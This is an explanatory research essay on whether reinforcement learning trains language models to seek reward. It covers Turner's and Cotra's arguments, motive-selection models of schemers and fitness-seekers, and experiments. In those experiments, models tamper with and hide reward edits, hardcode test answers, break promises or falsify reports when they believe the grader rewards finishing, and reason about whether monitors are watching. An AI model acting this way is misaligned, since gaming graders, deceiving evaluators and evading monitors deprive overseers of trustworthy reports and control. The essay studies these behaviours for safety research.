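Under the careful rater, concern for the shop and prediction both lead to disclosure and earn the same reward. Concern still gains more because it already determines the action more often. If training continues in small steps until the habit is down to 1 percent, concern for the shop reaches about 96 percent and prediction falls to about 3 percent. Swapping their starting shares would also swap their final shares.

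Training with the hurried rater weakens concern for the shop and mainly strengthens the habit, though it also strengthens prediction a little. The rater's approval determines both updates, but neither does much to strengthen an interest in approval.

In a real network, motives share the same weights, so an update may also strengthen something that had no part in the decision. Turner's essay originally said that reward strengthens the computations that led to it. In November 2022 he corrected this to say only that reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations, and that this shapes the agent's thinking.

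### Selecting for reward and for what comes with it

Turner argues that selecting models for high reward need not produce models that aim for reward, just as evolution selected people for passing on their genes but people don't mainly aim at that. Selection for reward selects equally strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects.

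Paul Christiano objected, much as Cotra does, that doing the task and getting reward are rarely the same, so a capable model will tend to score higher by aiming for reward. He also thinks evolution is a poor counterexample, because people have a fairly strong desire for healthy grandchildren.

Christiano is right that training favors honesty and pleasing the evaluator equally only where the evaluator makes no mistakes. Where the evaluator errs, training selects against honesty, but the model could still be learning a habit rather than an interest in approval.

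Turner also doubts that training would find reward-optimizing behavior. Some learning algorithms provably reach the best possible policy, but the proofs assume conditions that don't hold in the real world. For example, they assume that the AI tries every action at least once, and a real AI that did this would quickly destroy itself.

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, measured how much the outcome of reinforcement learning depends on what a model tries. They trained small language models on 9 million written puzzle games in which a key usually opens a chest, but sometimes the lock has changed and only a hammer works. The best strategy for a reliable lock is to try the key twice and then switch to the hammer.

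When this switch appeared in 1 in 23 of the training games' decisions after two failures, 21 of 30 reinforcement learning runs learned it. When it appeared in at most 1 in 232, none of 90 runs learned it, and training made the switch even rarer. But with four to eight times as much reinforcement learning, 15 of 20 runs at the 1-in-232 level learned it.

The models learned by comparing groups of attempts at the same puzzle, and the best predictor of success was how many groups would contain at least one winning switch. About 35 such groups gave even odds of success. Suppose the shop's assistant predicted its evaluator in one attempt in 10,000, and that this worked every time. In groups of 16, it would need about 350,000 attempts to get 35 groups with at least one such prediction. This estimate is rough because the threshold depended on the training recipe and the size of the model, but it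 suggests that a rare strategy may take over in a long training run even if it stays rare in a short one.

In 191 of 210 runs, the model learned to switch either for all nine kinds of obstacle or for none. In one run, its tendency to switch rose by 93 percentage points on an obstacle where it had never tried switching during training. If predicting the evaluator spreads in the same way, a model that learned to do it on some tasks could also do it on tasks where doing so had never earned reward.

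### Agents that plan

In 2023 Turner added a note limiting his essay to methods like REINFORCE, which adjust a policy directly and don't plan. The pseudonymous writer gwern thinks this leaves out the systems that matter most. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go and chess, searches through possible moves before choosing one. A neural network estimates how good each position is, but enough search corrects the network's mistakes. The program will give up pieces or territory if that makes winning more likely.

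Turner replied that the search relies on estimates learned from past rewards, so AlphaZero may be pursuing something that came with reward, such as winning. Board games can't settle this disagreement, because winning and getting reward always coincide and no legal move changes how the game is scored.

gwern also argues that REINFORCE itself can produce a model that pursues reward. Suppose a network has to choose between two levers, only one of which pays. A simple network learns to pull the left one, and keeps pulling it if the levers are swapped after training. A network that remembers recent payoffs can instead learn to change levers after about five failures, with no further change to its weights. The training method does no planning, yet the second network follows the reward wherever it goes.

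This is a good counterexample to any claim that such methods can't produce reward-following behavior. It applies less directly to a language model that never sees its score while working. A coding agent is closer to the lever example, because it often sees test results and can keep changing its program until the tests pass.

Another objection is that developers themselves aim for high reward. They compare training methods by score and try to fix those that miss high-scoring strategies, so Turner's point about exploration becomes less reassuring over time. But this doesn't establish which motives the higher-scoring models will have.

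### Models that already know about reward

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner asks why an agent early in training wouldn't think "putting trash away will lead to reward" and then have that thought strengthened. He replies that if the room is blue, we could just as well ask why it wouldn't think "putting trash away will lead to the wall being blue".

The comparison works for an agent that starts out knowing nothing, but Cotra pointed out that a language model has already read about reward before reinforcement learning begins. This matters because, by Turner's own account, the most direct way for an agent to become a reward optimizer is to already make some decisions with reward in mind. Turner did mention in the essay that starting from a language model would change things in ways he hadn't analyzed.

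In the update example, this knowledge could mean that prediction starts with a share above zero, which the hurried rater's scores could then increase. The share might still be tiny, though.

Training on many kinds of task could make reasoning about reward common even if it starts out rare. *Physics of RL*, an essay from March 2026, models a competition between this reasoning and separate habits for each task. The reasoning can win if it gives the model an initial advantage, if it carries over between tasks at least as well as the habits do, and if there are enough different tasks. The rarer it is at first, the more variety it needs. The essay describes its assumptions as unrealistic, including that each attempt either involves reward-seeking or doesn't. Turner anticipated the basic point in 2022, but noted that varied training selects just as strongly for doing the rewarded tasks.

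### What Turner changed in 2025

Turner had argued that reward-seeking could become a main goal only if it took hold early in reinforcement learning, when the agent would not yet have learned about reward. He withdrew this argument in December 2025 because language models have already learned about reward before reinforcement learning begins. He now considers direct reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022, partly for this reason and partly for two others. Models may have learned the stereotype that smart AIs always seek reward, and may act accordingly. Shaping a model's priorities has also proved easier than he expected, so developers could probably make a reward optimizer deliberately.

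He still holds that models don't aim for reward simply by definition and that realistic reward functions don't represent goals, and he still expects that models trained by reinforcement learning won't mainly try to optimize reward. In his view, a model that hardcodes the answers to tests is gaming a specification, which doesn't show that it wants reward for its own sake. Even written reasoning about "getting higher reward" is ambiguous. The model may mean only that it wants to do well, it may be imitating what it has read about AI, or it may want reward as a means to something else.

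This distinction is clearer than his original definition. Read literally, that definition could cover a coding model that reliably chose hardcoded answers over a working program, regardless of why it did so.

Turner turned his view into two falsifiable predictions. The first would fail if somebody published a credible demonstration of a model that met all of these conditions:

- Given a clear choice, it prefers more reward without the task to the task without more reward, more than 70 percent of the time across varied tasks.
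- It developed this preference through standard reinforcement learning, without instructions to maximize reward or training on examples of doing so.
- It tries to influence the reward signal itself, for example by changing stored values or deceiving whatever assigns the reward.

To refute the second prediction, researchers would also need evidence that the preference didn't come from reading about AI, such as the same preference in a model trained on text that never mentioned AI.

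Both predictions could hold even if models become much more interested in pleasing evaluators. The rise in reward-seeking that Højmark and colleagues found wouldn't count, because they measured whether models followed a grader's preferences, not whether they tried to interfere with the reward. Deceiving the evaluator might count, so the shop's selective hider could meet the third condition. A model that honestly told its evaluator whatever it expected to score well would not meet that condition.

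### A chance to edit the reward function

Turner cites Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) as evidence for his third claim. Anthropic trained a model on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious cheating. An early task rewarded the model for agreeing with users' politics, and a later one for altering a checklist to make unfinished work look finished. Anthropic then put the model in a situation it had never been trained on, where it could edit a copy of its own code to increase its reward.

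The model tampered with its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14 percent, and hid the tampering in 7 of them (Turner gives 8 in about 33,000). A model trained only to be helpful never tampered in 100,000 trials. Training the model not to flatter users reduced the tampering substantially but didn't eliminate it, and adding training for harmlessness made no significant difference.

The low rate fits Turner's view, since the model left its reward alone more than 99.8 percent of the time even though it had learned to cheat in several ways. But the tampering also shows that a model can learn more than the behavior it was rewarded for. This model had earned reward for flattery and false checklists, and it occasionally went on to the more serious act of tampering with its reward.

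Anthropic set up the experiment to make tampering possible. It told the model that it was in training and gave it a hidden place to plan. Anthropic also said that its everyday models of the time probably had little situational awareness, and it drew no conclusions about how they would behave in realistic settings. The results are more than two years old.

The experiment also tested only one way of pursuing reward, which was editing a number in a file. A model could strongly pursue the evaluator's approval without any tendency to do that. Turner acknowledges that when he wrote his revision, nobody had experimental data on reward optimization without tampering.

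### When the evaluator rewards the wrong behavior

Turner's argument shows that we can't infer that a model has learned to value approval just because training rewards it. The argument doesn't guarantee that the model will learn to value helping, because when the evaluator is wrong, it rewards the wrong behavior.

Even if the assistant in the thousand-program example never thinks about the evaluator, and just has some tendency to disclose flaws and some tendency to hide them, a better evaluator reverses what it learns. Hiding every flaw scores higher than disclosure when the evaluator misses 60 flaws, but not when it misses 6, so training with the better evaluator strengthens the tendency to disclose instead of the tendency to hide.

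A better evaluator therefore helps more if Turner is right than if Cotra is. It gives a model like Cotra's Alex fewer opportunities to deceive without changing its motive, but it can also improve the values of a model whose values follow rewarded behavior. Turner advises developers to stop looking for an objective that is safe to maximize and to concentrate on building good thinking into the model. Developers who do this through reinforcement learning still need an evaluator that can recognize behavior worth strengthening.

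The assistant can also learn habits specific enough to reproduce the evaluator's mistakes. If all six flaws that the good evaluator misses involve late-night sales, the assistant could learn to stay quiet about late-night sales and disclose everything else, without considering who reads its reports. On these thousand jobs, it would behave exactly like the selective hider and earn the same 953 points.

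If the shop announced that a new rater would check late-night sales, the selective hider would immediately start disclosing flaws in those sales, while the assistant with the habit would keep hiding them until training corrected it. If the assistants met a new kind of flaw that no rater could detect, the selective hider would hide it, and the other assistant would probably disclose it, as it does with most flaws.

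## Which motives training favors when several earn the same reward

The selective hider and the assistant that habitually keeps quiet about late-night sales both earn 953 points, so their scores can't explain why training would produce one and not the other. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) set out a method for working out which motives best fit the training process, and discuss what else could decide between motives that fit equally well.

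### From an action to lasting influence

In their model, many patterns of computation produce an AI's decisions, and each pattern can gain or lose influence. A pattern has influence to the extent that the AI would act differently without it. They call a pattern a motivation to seek X if it favors whatever actions it predicts will lead to X. X can be anything from long-term power to a closing bracket after every opening one.

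A pattern gains influence to the extent that the actions it leads to cause it to gain influence. To apply this rule, Mallen and Shlegeris draw a graph with arrows from causes to effects. For a simple coding agent, it runs roughly like this:

1. The agent writes a program and a report.
2. The program passes some number of tests, and a reward model scores the work.
3. The two results add up to the reward.
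4. The reward decides how much the update strengthens the patterns behind the agent's actions, and so how much influence they have once the company deploys the model.
5. That influence has further consequences, such as money or power for whatever the model favors.

One can judge a motive to pursue X by finding X on the graph and asking whether an agent pursuing it would increase its own influence at step 4. X itself doesn't have to cause reward. Suppose the shop's assistant wants to see high numbers in the file that records its scores. If it can edit the file without changing the scores that training uses, it will do that and gain no influence. If it can't edit the file, its best option is to do work that scores well, and training strengthens the motive. How well a motive fits can therefore depend on what the model can do.

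### Three kinds of motive that fit best

Fitness-seekers want influence over the deployed model for its own sake, or want something that leads to it almost directly, such as reward. Schemers want a later consequence of that influence. A schemer that wanted as many paperclips as possible in the long run would be deceptively aligned in Hubinger and colleagues' sense. The remaining possibility is a mixture of narrower motives that together produce high-scoring behavior. For instance, the assistant might like passing tests and sounding confident, and dislike mentioning late-night sales.

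All three could earn the highest possible reward in training, but they would probably behave differently afterwards:

| What the assistant wants | Why it scores well in training | What it would probably do after training |
|---|---|---|
| High scores | Scores are its goal | Act as if someone might still be scoring it |
| Paperclips in the long run | It has to survive training to make them | Try to gain lasting power |
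| Several narrower things | Together they match what the evaluator rewards | Depends on the mixture, but perhaps much the same as before |

Redwood Research divides fitness-seekers further by what they want. One kind wants reward for the whole episode, meaning all the actions that share a reward. Another wants only the return on its current action, meaning the rewards from that step onward that ordinary reinforcement learning credits to the action. If developers give a single undiscounted reward at the end, the two kinds behave identically. MONA, which scores each step separately, favors the second kind, though it can also produce mixtures of habits.

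A third kind of motive is to keep influence over the model, even at the expense of reward. Suppose the developers credibly offer the assistant full marks for sabotaging the accounts, and it knows they will retrain any model that accepts. An assistant that wants reward on the episode accepts, but one that wants influence declines to avoid being retrained, which makes it much harder to detect.

Current models hardcode the answers to tests and play down problems in their work. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) argues that this misbehavior increasingly resembles fitness-seeking but is still somewhat incoherent. A mixture of narrower motives would also easily explain the incoherence.

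### How far the intended motive falls short

The shop wants an assistant that discloses every flaw. In the thousand-program example, such an assistant scored lower than the selective hider whenever the evaluator missed a flaw. The intended motive therefore fits the reward less well, though a better evaluator narrows the difference.

Mallen and Shlegeris count poor fit against a motive but don't think it rules the motive out, because training usually stops before behavior is optimal. A few unintended habits could also earn the reward that the motive alone would miss. For example, an assistant that wanted to help the shop but had a blind spot about late-night sales would earn all 953 points.

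Training might change a model's beliefs rather than its motive. If a helpful model keeps losing reward because it won't hardcode the answer to a faulty test, it may conclude that its developers want hardcoded answers. It would then behave like a reward-seeker in training. But it would stop if someone convinced it that the developers didn't want hardcoded answers, whereas a reward-seeker would stop only if it expected the scores to change.

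### A head start tends to grow

Mallen and Shlegeris compare training to Bayesian inference. Reward shifts the odds between motives, but the result also depends on the starting odds, many of which are set by pretraining. They think many current models finish reinforcement learning without picking up some tricks that would have earned reward, because the models never tried them.

When motives earn equal reward, the starting odds matter even more. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) analyze a model that chooses among fixed policies and learns only how often to use each, in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. They prove that if two policies both earn the top reward and one starts out more common, its lead over the other keeps growing as long as the model still sometimes uses a worse policy. Concern for the shop gained on prediction in the same way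 under the careful rater.

They also trained the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 to answer multiple-choice questions using one of two policies, named "Alice" and "Bob". Alice answered correctly when the prompt was labeled A and refused when it was labeled B. Bob did the opposite. At first, the model used each name about half the time.

Barzdukas and colleagues then rewarded correct answers to questions labeled A, without rewarding either name. The model almost always became Alice. Its accuracy on A rose from 40 to 63 percent, and its accuracy on B fell from 40 percent to zero, although the questions were the same. Rewarding Alice's answers also made the model adopt her refusals. A motive could bring untested behavior with it in the same way. But the researchers had put both policies into the model, so the experiment doesn't show which motives arise naturally.

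Chance can also create a head start. Geodesic simulated training runs in which two equally rewarded actions started out equally likely. Different runs came to favor different actions, depending on which one the model sampled early. Larger batches and smaller updates reduced the effect.

### Simplicity, speed and the number of possible goals

Mallen and Shlegeris list other influences, which don't all favor the same motives. A single goal that applies everywhere may take up less of the network than a separate habit for every situation, which favors fitness-seekers and schemers over mixtures. But habits are faster, because a fitness-seeker has to work out what will score well, and a schemer also has to work out why scoring well serves its distant goal.

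A schemer's extra reasoning step, something like "pursue reward only while it helps me make paperclips", may not last. If chasing reward is always the best choice in training, the condition never changes the model's behavior and could gradually disappear, leaving a fitness-seeker.

Counting possible goals favors schemers, because almost any long-term goal gives a model a reason to get through training. But this argument has the same weakness as counting the objectives that fit a training record. The intended motive also has an advantage, because developers can describe it to the model at length, which may make it the most prominent explanation of why the model should behave well.

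Nobody knows how to weigh these influences against each other, so any overall estimate is partly a guess. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward?* (2026) makes an estimate for the narrower question of whether a near-future model that seeks reward would pursue it only in its current episode or also in other episodes of the same model. Pretraining may favor the wider goal, since people usually write about an AI as a single thing with one name.

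Training can instead favor reward-seekers that care only about the current episode. The assistant described earlier hides a flaw, then earns a separate reward for confessing to it. If it cares only about the current episode, it confesses. If it also cares about later episodes, it may keep quiet so that the developers don't close the loophole, and so lose the reward for confessing. It could confess now to protect its goal for later, but near-future models may not be good at such planning. The essay gives 55 percent to reward-seekers that care only about the current episode, 25 percent to ones that care about other episodes and protect that goal during training, and 20 percent to ones that care about other episodes but don't protect that goal.

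### Does honesty start ahead?

Cotra doubts that any of this gives honesty a decisive advantage. In the *Appendices* to her essay she answers three arguments that it does.

The first is that honesty may be easier for a model, as it is for people, than maintaining a false story alongside its real beliefs. Cotra replies that people lie when the stakes are high enough, as undercover agents must, and that a model may not share the evolutionary history that made lying hard for us.

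Another argument is that a model may learn early that clever tricks are wrong, because evaluators catch its clumsy first attempts. Similarly, most adults don't look for chances to steal, even though they could get away with more than they could as children. Cotra thinks a model could just as easily pick up some other attitude that went with early success, such as curiosity. She also doubts that an early dislike of tricks would survive steady, substantial rewards for deception.

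Some researchers point out that neural networks often generalize better than theory predicts. Cotra replies that they are surprisingly good at finding behavior that earns high reward. That isn't reassuring when the behavior that earns high reward differs from good behavior.

When honesty earns as much reward as deception, though, training doesn't steadily wear down an early habit of honesty, and a head start should help honesty as much as any other motive. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* (2026) argues that models have such a head start because they are cooperative and reasonably well-intentioned before the heaviest reinforcement learning begins. Because reward constrains motives less than it constrains actions, developers may also be able to encourage good motives without reducing the reward a model earns, so training would be less likely to undo their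 work. The essay acknowledges that this is largely untested. A model might learn to describe its motives as good while something else drove its behavior.

Geodesic adds that a schemer may behave slightly worse than an honest model, since it has some chance of defecting. If so, the honest motive would earn slightly more reward, and training would favor it even from a lower starting share.

A head start is less secure when the evaluator errs. Geodesic considers a model that can solve 80 percent of its tasks properly, while cheating always works. Suppose it begins by failing 90 percent of the time, making a proper attempt 9 percent of the time and cheating 1 percent of the time. The average reward is 0.082. Under the update rule used earlier for the assistant's three tendencies, and with a step size of 1, the pushes are

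$$0.09\times(0.8-0.082)\approx0.065 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.01\times(1-0.082)\approx0.009$$

Training at first reinforces proper attempts about seven times as strongly as cheating, so the model learns to do the work first. But once the model rarely fails, the average reward is close to 0.8, and proper attempts no longer earn more than that. Cheating still earns more, so with enough further training it replaces proper attempts. A good start delays this outcome, perhaps until after training ends, but only a change in the rewards removes the pressure to cheat.

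### When reasoning about reward pays

*Physics of RL* asks when a model would come to reason about reward at all. Let $p$ be the chance that it does so on a given attempt, $s$ its average score when it does, and $l$ its average score when it relies on habits learned for the task. Its expected reward is

$$R = p\,s+(1-p)\,l$$

Training can't set $p$ directly, so the essay makes it depend on an adjustable number $x$ through the sigmoid function, which keeps it between 0 and 1:

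$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}, \qquad \frac{dp}{dx}=p(1-p)$$

If $s$ and $l$ are held fixed, the push on $x$ is the slope of $R$:

$$\frac{dR}{dx}=\frac{dp}{dx}\,(s-l)=p(1-p)(s-l)$$

Suppose the shop's assistant reasons about reward in 1 percent of its attempts, and scores 0.8 when it does and 0.6 when it doesn't. The initial push toward reasoning about reward is $0.01\times0.99\times0.2$, or about 0.002. With a step size of 1, it takes about 540 updates for the assistant to reason about reward in half of its attempts.

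If both scores are 0.8, the push is zero, so on average the chance stays at 1 percent however long training lasts. Random variation in the samples could still move it.

Removing the evaluator's errors eliminates one source of the gap between $s$ and $l$, but the two can still differ. Asking what the evaluator will check might remind the assistant to test late-night sales, so that it writes a better program and earns a higher score honestly. Training would then strengthen reasoning about reward even though the evaluator had made no mistake.

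### Why more varied training could favor it

Habits improve with practice, so $l$ doesn't stay fixed. Suppose the assistant's habits close the gap of 0.2 at a steady rate over 100 updates, after which the two approaches tie. On one task, the chance of reasoning about reward rises only from 1 to 1.1 percent before training stops favoring it.

Now train on $N$ tasks at once. Suppose the habits are useful only for the task that taught them, while a tenth of each push toward reasoning about reward carries over to every other task. The push on each task is then multiplied by

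$$1+0.1\,(N-1)$$

Reasoning about reward now reaches even odds before the habits catch up if there are about 100 tasks. If it starts at 0.1 percent, it needs about 1,000 tasks, so in this example making the reasoning ten times rarer multiplies the number of tasks needed by about ten. The essay finds a similar pattern in its fuller model, where a plot of the number of tasks needed against the starting chance is close to a straight line on logarithmic scales.

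The advantage of reasoning about reward depends on transfer between tasks. If the assistant's habits transferred just as well, they would close the gap about 11 times faster on 100 tasks, and the chance would again stop at 1.1 percent. The essay also reports simulations in which tasks differed from each other and transfer was greater between similar ones. In those simulations, variety favored reasoning about reward as long as it scored better on average and transferred no worse than the habits.

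The model rests on several simplifying assumptions:

- Each attempt either involves reasoning about reward or doesn't.
- Either approach could eventually earn a perfect score.
- Getting better at a task with one approach doesn't help with the other.
- Transfer from different tasks simply adds up.
- The model trains on all the tasks at the same time.

The third is especially doubtful, because an assistant that has learned to total sales correctly can use that skill whatever it is thinking about. The essay notes that if habits improved the reward-seeking approach but not the reverse, reward-seeking would win more easily. A commenter countered that the essay's model includes no penalty for learning to reason about reward, and that such reasoning might not be worth learning if it mostly relied on skill at the task anyway.

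Whether such reasoning transfers better than habits is an empirical question. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (2026) reports that language models trained in four games with built-in loopholes often learned to exploit them without being told to. According to IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave*, these skills carried over to new tasks and became more common as models became more capable. This is some support for the assumption that reasoning transfers better, but a model can look for loopholes out of habit, without thinking about who assigns the reward. The essay proposes a more direct test, in which researchers would first train a small model to reason about reward more often than it naturally does, then run reinforcement learning on one task at a time and measure how much the reasoning and the habits each spread to the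 other tasks.

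## Tests of whether trained models follow their graders

The selective hider changes its behavior when it learns of a new rater, but an assistant with a fixed habit does not. Højmark and colleagues used this difference to test for reward-seeking. They changed what a model believed about its grader, tried to keep everything else the same, and measured how much its behavior changed.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

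Stating a new belief in the prompt doesn't work well as a way to change what a model believes. The beliefs have to be false, and some are odd, such as that OpenAI's leadership insists on a particular kind of loop, so a model would probably doubt them. A capable model may also think the statement is a test. When OpenAI's GPT-5.5 read in a prompt that its grader and its user wanted different coding styles, it reasoned that this was a test and wrote in the user's style.

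Højmark and colleagues therefore trained the models further on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers written as though the false claim were true. The documents described what the grader rewards but never showed a model acting on it, so the models had no behavior to imitate. Most of the beliefs were about coding style choices with no right answer, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks.

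Changing one of a model's beliefs isn't enough to show whether it follows its grader, because the change can affect its other beliefs. If a model learns that its grader rewards double quotation marks and starts using them, it may be following the grader, or it may have concluded that users want them too. Something similar happened in early trials, when a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain style, reasoned that the leadership would want to respect the law, and adopted the style.

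The solution was to train two copies of each model, each with a built-in conflict. In one copy's documents, the grader $G$ prefers a feature $f$ and some other party $D$ prefers the opposite. In the other copy's documents, they swap preferences. If $R$ is the share of a copy's outputs that have the feature, the measure of reward-seeking is

$$\text{gap}=R(G_f,D_{\neg f})-R(G_{\neg f},D_f)$$

If 80 percent of the first copy's programs use double quotation marks and 30 percent of the second's do, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favor. A model that followed neither party would have a gap of about zero. The other party was users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European regulation. The regulation served as a control because a coding model has little reason to follow it. The researchers matched the two parties' documents in number, length and tone.

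A difference in percentages can hide a change when a feature is already very common or very rare. For averages across tasks, they therefore compared log-odds:

$$\Delta=\ln\frac{R_1}{1-R_1}-\ln\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}$$

where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the two copies' rates.

### Trying the test on models with known aims

To check whether the gap measures what it should, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI: one to please graders, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the test identified the right party every time. For example, the grader-pleasing version followed the grader's preference over users' by 81 points on one style feature.

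The results were less clear on three other sets of tasks, where the user-pleasing version leaned slightly toward the grader. The researchers point out that the original model already leaned that way, and that training it to please users had worked least well. The user-pleasing version had still moved toward users compared with the original. The test therefore seems better at detecting a change in a model than at showing which party the model favors most, especially since one party's documents might be more convincing than another's.

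Two further models gave a more independent check. Redwood Research had trained them by reinforcement learning on programming tasks until they learned to cheat by changing the tests. The average gap on one style feature was 86 points in the version based on gpt-oss-120b, up from 33 in the original model, and 15 points in the version based on Kimi K2.5, up from 2. Redwood already had the impression that the gpt-oss-120b version sought reward more strongly. The invented documents never mentioned changing tests, so the training had apparently taught the models more than how to do that.

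### How o3 changed during training

The main experiment used four checkpoints, or saved versions, from the reinforcement learning run that went into OpenAI's o3. The run was meant to improve capabilities, and the checkpoints had no safety training. The researchers made 36 altered copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three style features, six pairs of parties and two directions of conflict, and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks.

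On average, the grader's advantage over each of the other parties grew between the early and late checkpoints, while the gaps among users, leadership and European law changed comparatively little. If later checkpoints had only learned the documents better, all the gaps should have widened. The increase in the grader's advantage was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and uncertain on the other two.

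Following a grader's taste in quotation marks does no harm, so Højmark and colleagues also set honesty against finishing the job. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing at any cost while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, which it needed to complete its task. These are the rates at which the copies broke the promise:

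| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The change of belief multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 early and about 68 late in training. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

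The evidence of reward-seeking is the difference between the copies, not the 87 percent itself. The late checkpoint already broke the promise about that often before it saw any of the documents, so they didn't teach it to lie. In the early checkpoint, both sets of documents pushed the rate well below where it started, probably because honesty comes up often in both.

The table also shows that the late checkpoint broke its promise less often than the early one when both believed that the grader rewarded honesty. A model that follows its grader more closely can therefore behave better under a grader that it expects to reward honesty. But its honesty then depends on that expectation, and the same model lies nine times in ten when it expects the opposite.

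### What the belief test leaves uncertain

These results come from one training run of one family of models, mostly on short programming tasks. They don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released, which had gone through safety training. Safety training may not remove the tendency to favor the grader, though, since the released version of gpt-oss-120b also showed it.

A negative result is hard to interpret. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training many times before the test worked reliably, so a small gap could mean either that a model doesn't seek reward or that it never adopted the new belief. The missing upward trend in Olmo 3 is ambiguous for the same reason. The test also compares only the parties that researchers think to include. Højmark and colleagues left out OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published rules for how its models should behave, which might influence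 a model more than the grader does.

The test also does not separate a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that wants it as a means to something else. A simpler experiment shows how hard it is to tell them apart. In *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, the instructions asked o3 checkpoints for one kind of number, while a stray line of data indicated that another kind would earn reward. The late checkpoint followed the stray line more often than either the early checkpoint or the released o3. It did this when the line used the word "reward", and during training it increasingly did so for "score" or "grade" as well, but not for "cost" or "loss". It sometimes still followed the line after a warning that people would read its reasoning if it disobeyed.

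In the discussion that followed, one participant argued that only a model seeking immediate reward would reveal itself this way, because a schemer with long-term plans would have behaved well. The reply was that the late checkpoint often convinced itself that the warning was a bluff, or that its developers secretly wanted it to take the hint. A schemer might also conclude, correctly, that nobody retrains a model over something so small. The behavior is consistent with either motive, and the model's written reasoning is too muddled to show which one it had.

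### Reasoning about the grader

Researchers first noticed the change in o3 by reading its reasoning. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, which OpenAI published in March 2026, defines metagaming as reasoning about how somebody might score or monitor the model's work when the scenario doesn't mention this. One o3 checkpoint, instructed not to use code for its calculations, considered whether anybody would find out if it did, decided that they would, and obeyed.

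Metagaming, which isn't in itself reward-seeking, became more common over the same training run. On alignment tests, the share of answers in which the model wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2 to 20.6 percent, even though the run included no alignment tasks. The model never wrote this on capability tests, but metagaming in the broader sense increased on both kinds of test.

Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase in metagaming. In the scenario about falsifying reports, metagaming rose steadily while the reasoning stayed about the same length. The increase also depended on incentives. In a scenario where scoring above a threshold would block the model's deployment, the model thought more and more about being tested as training went on. When the researchers reversed the rule, so that a low score would block deployment, they saw no such increase.

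Behavior didn't consistently get worse as metagaming increased. In a scenario about a power-seeking survey, the model reasoned more about oversight and reward as training progressed, but its rate of misaligned answers ended close to where it began. OpenAI also found no sign of the villainous persona that some models adopt after learning to cheat.

Between the late checkpoint and the released o3, which had gone through alignment training, the results diverged:

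| Scenario | Metagaming before | Metagaming after | Misaligned actions before | Misaligned actions after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An impossible programming task | 62.1% | 58.3% | – | – |
| Questions where a high score blocks deployment | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |
| Reports that the model could falsify | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |

The last row may show a success, with the model having learned to report honestly for good reasons. But the model may instead have learned that graders reward honest reports in this kind of scenario, and stopped writing down how it reaches that conclusion. Either change would produce the same reports and the same drop in metagaming. OpenAI said it was still working on a way to tell them apart. A belief test could help, since it doesn't rely on what the model writes, but the published o3 results cover only checkpoints from before safety training.

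### Is it just reading the question?

Some critics think the idea of metagaming is confused. A language model has to infer from text alone who wrote a prompt and what they want. Someone who plans to mark the model's work may well want it to think about what would earn a good mark, while someone else may want it to ignore the marking. Prompt writers rarely state which they want, and a model that tries to work it out is already reasoning about the writer, which could itself count as metagaming. These critics think the researchers are faulting the model for not knowing what they wanted when they hadn't told it.

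The researchers reply that they never called metagaming harmful in itself, and that many cases are clear enough. If a model decides not to cheat because a monitor might be watching, it is considering something that isn't in the task description. Its reason matters even though the action is right, because that reason won't apply when the model thinks nobody is watching.

The objection makes metagaming rates a poor measure of bad motives. It is weaker against the belief test, where the documents say outright that users or developers want one thing and the grader another. A model that was only trying to work out what people wanted from it should follow the users or developers. It could still treat the grader's preference as the best clue to what its developers really want, whatever they say, and the test can't fully rule this out.

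Critics also point out that these models rarely look for a grader in everyday use, and suggest that they pursue reward mainly in work that looks like an exam. OpenAI's figures are consistent with this. It confirmed metagaming in about 0.01 percent of sampled internal conversations with Codex, its coding agent, and in about 0.03 percent of sampled ChatGPT turns from public use. The two figures come from different models, so they aren't comparable. But some people who leave models to work alone for hours report that the models cheat fairly often.

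### Newer models

Anthropic has looked for awareness of graders in its models' internal activity instead of their writing, using monitors described in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes at release. Højmark and colleagues report that one monitor detected signs of this awareness in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it.

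Claude Fable 5 had distinct internal representations for training environments that were easy to exploit and ones that weren't. This distinction grew during training, as did the model's unwritten reasoning about graders. When Anthropic suppressed the model's representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward. But Anthropic judged that this representation was mostly a passive belief that somebody would grade the output. Suppressing it mainly reduced habits of style and presentation, and didn't make the model noticeably more misaligned.

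Anthropic reported how often Claude Mythos 5.2 showed awareness of being tested, which overlaps with awareness of a grader but is not the same. An investigator with access to the model's internal activity reviewed transcripts, and a judge model scored each from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant the awareness was connected to a specific choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5.

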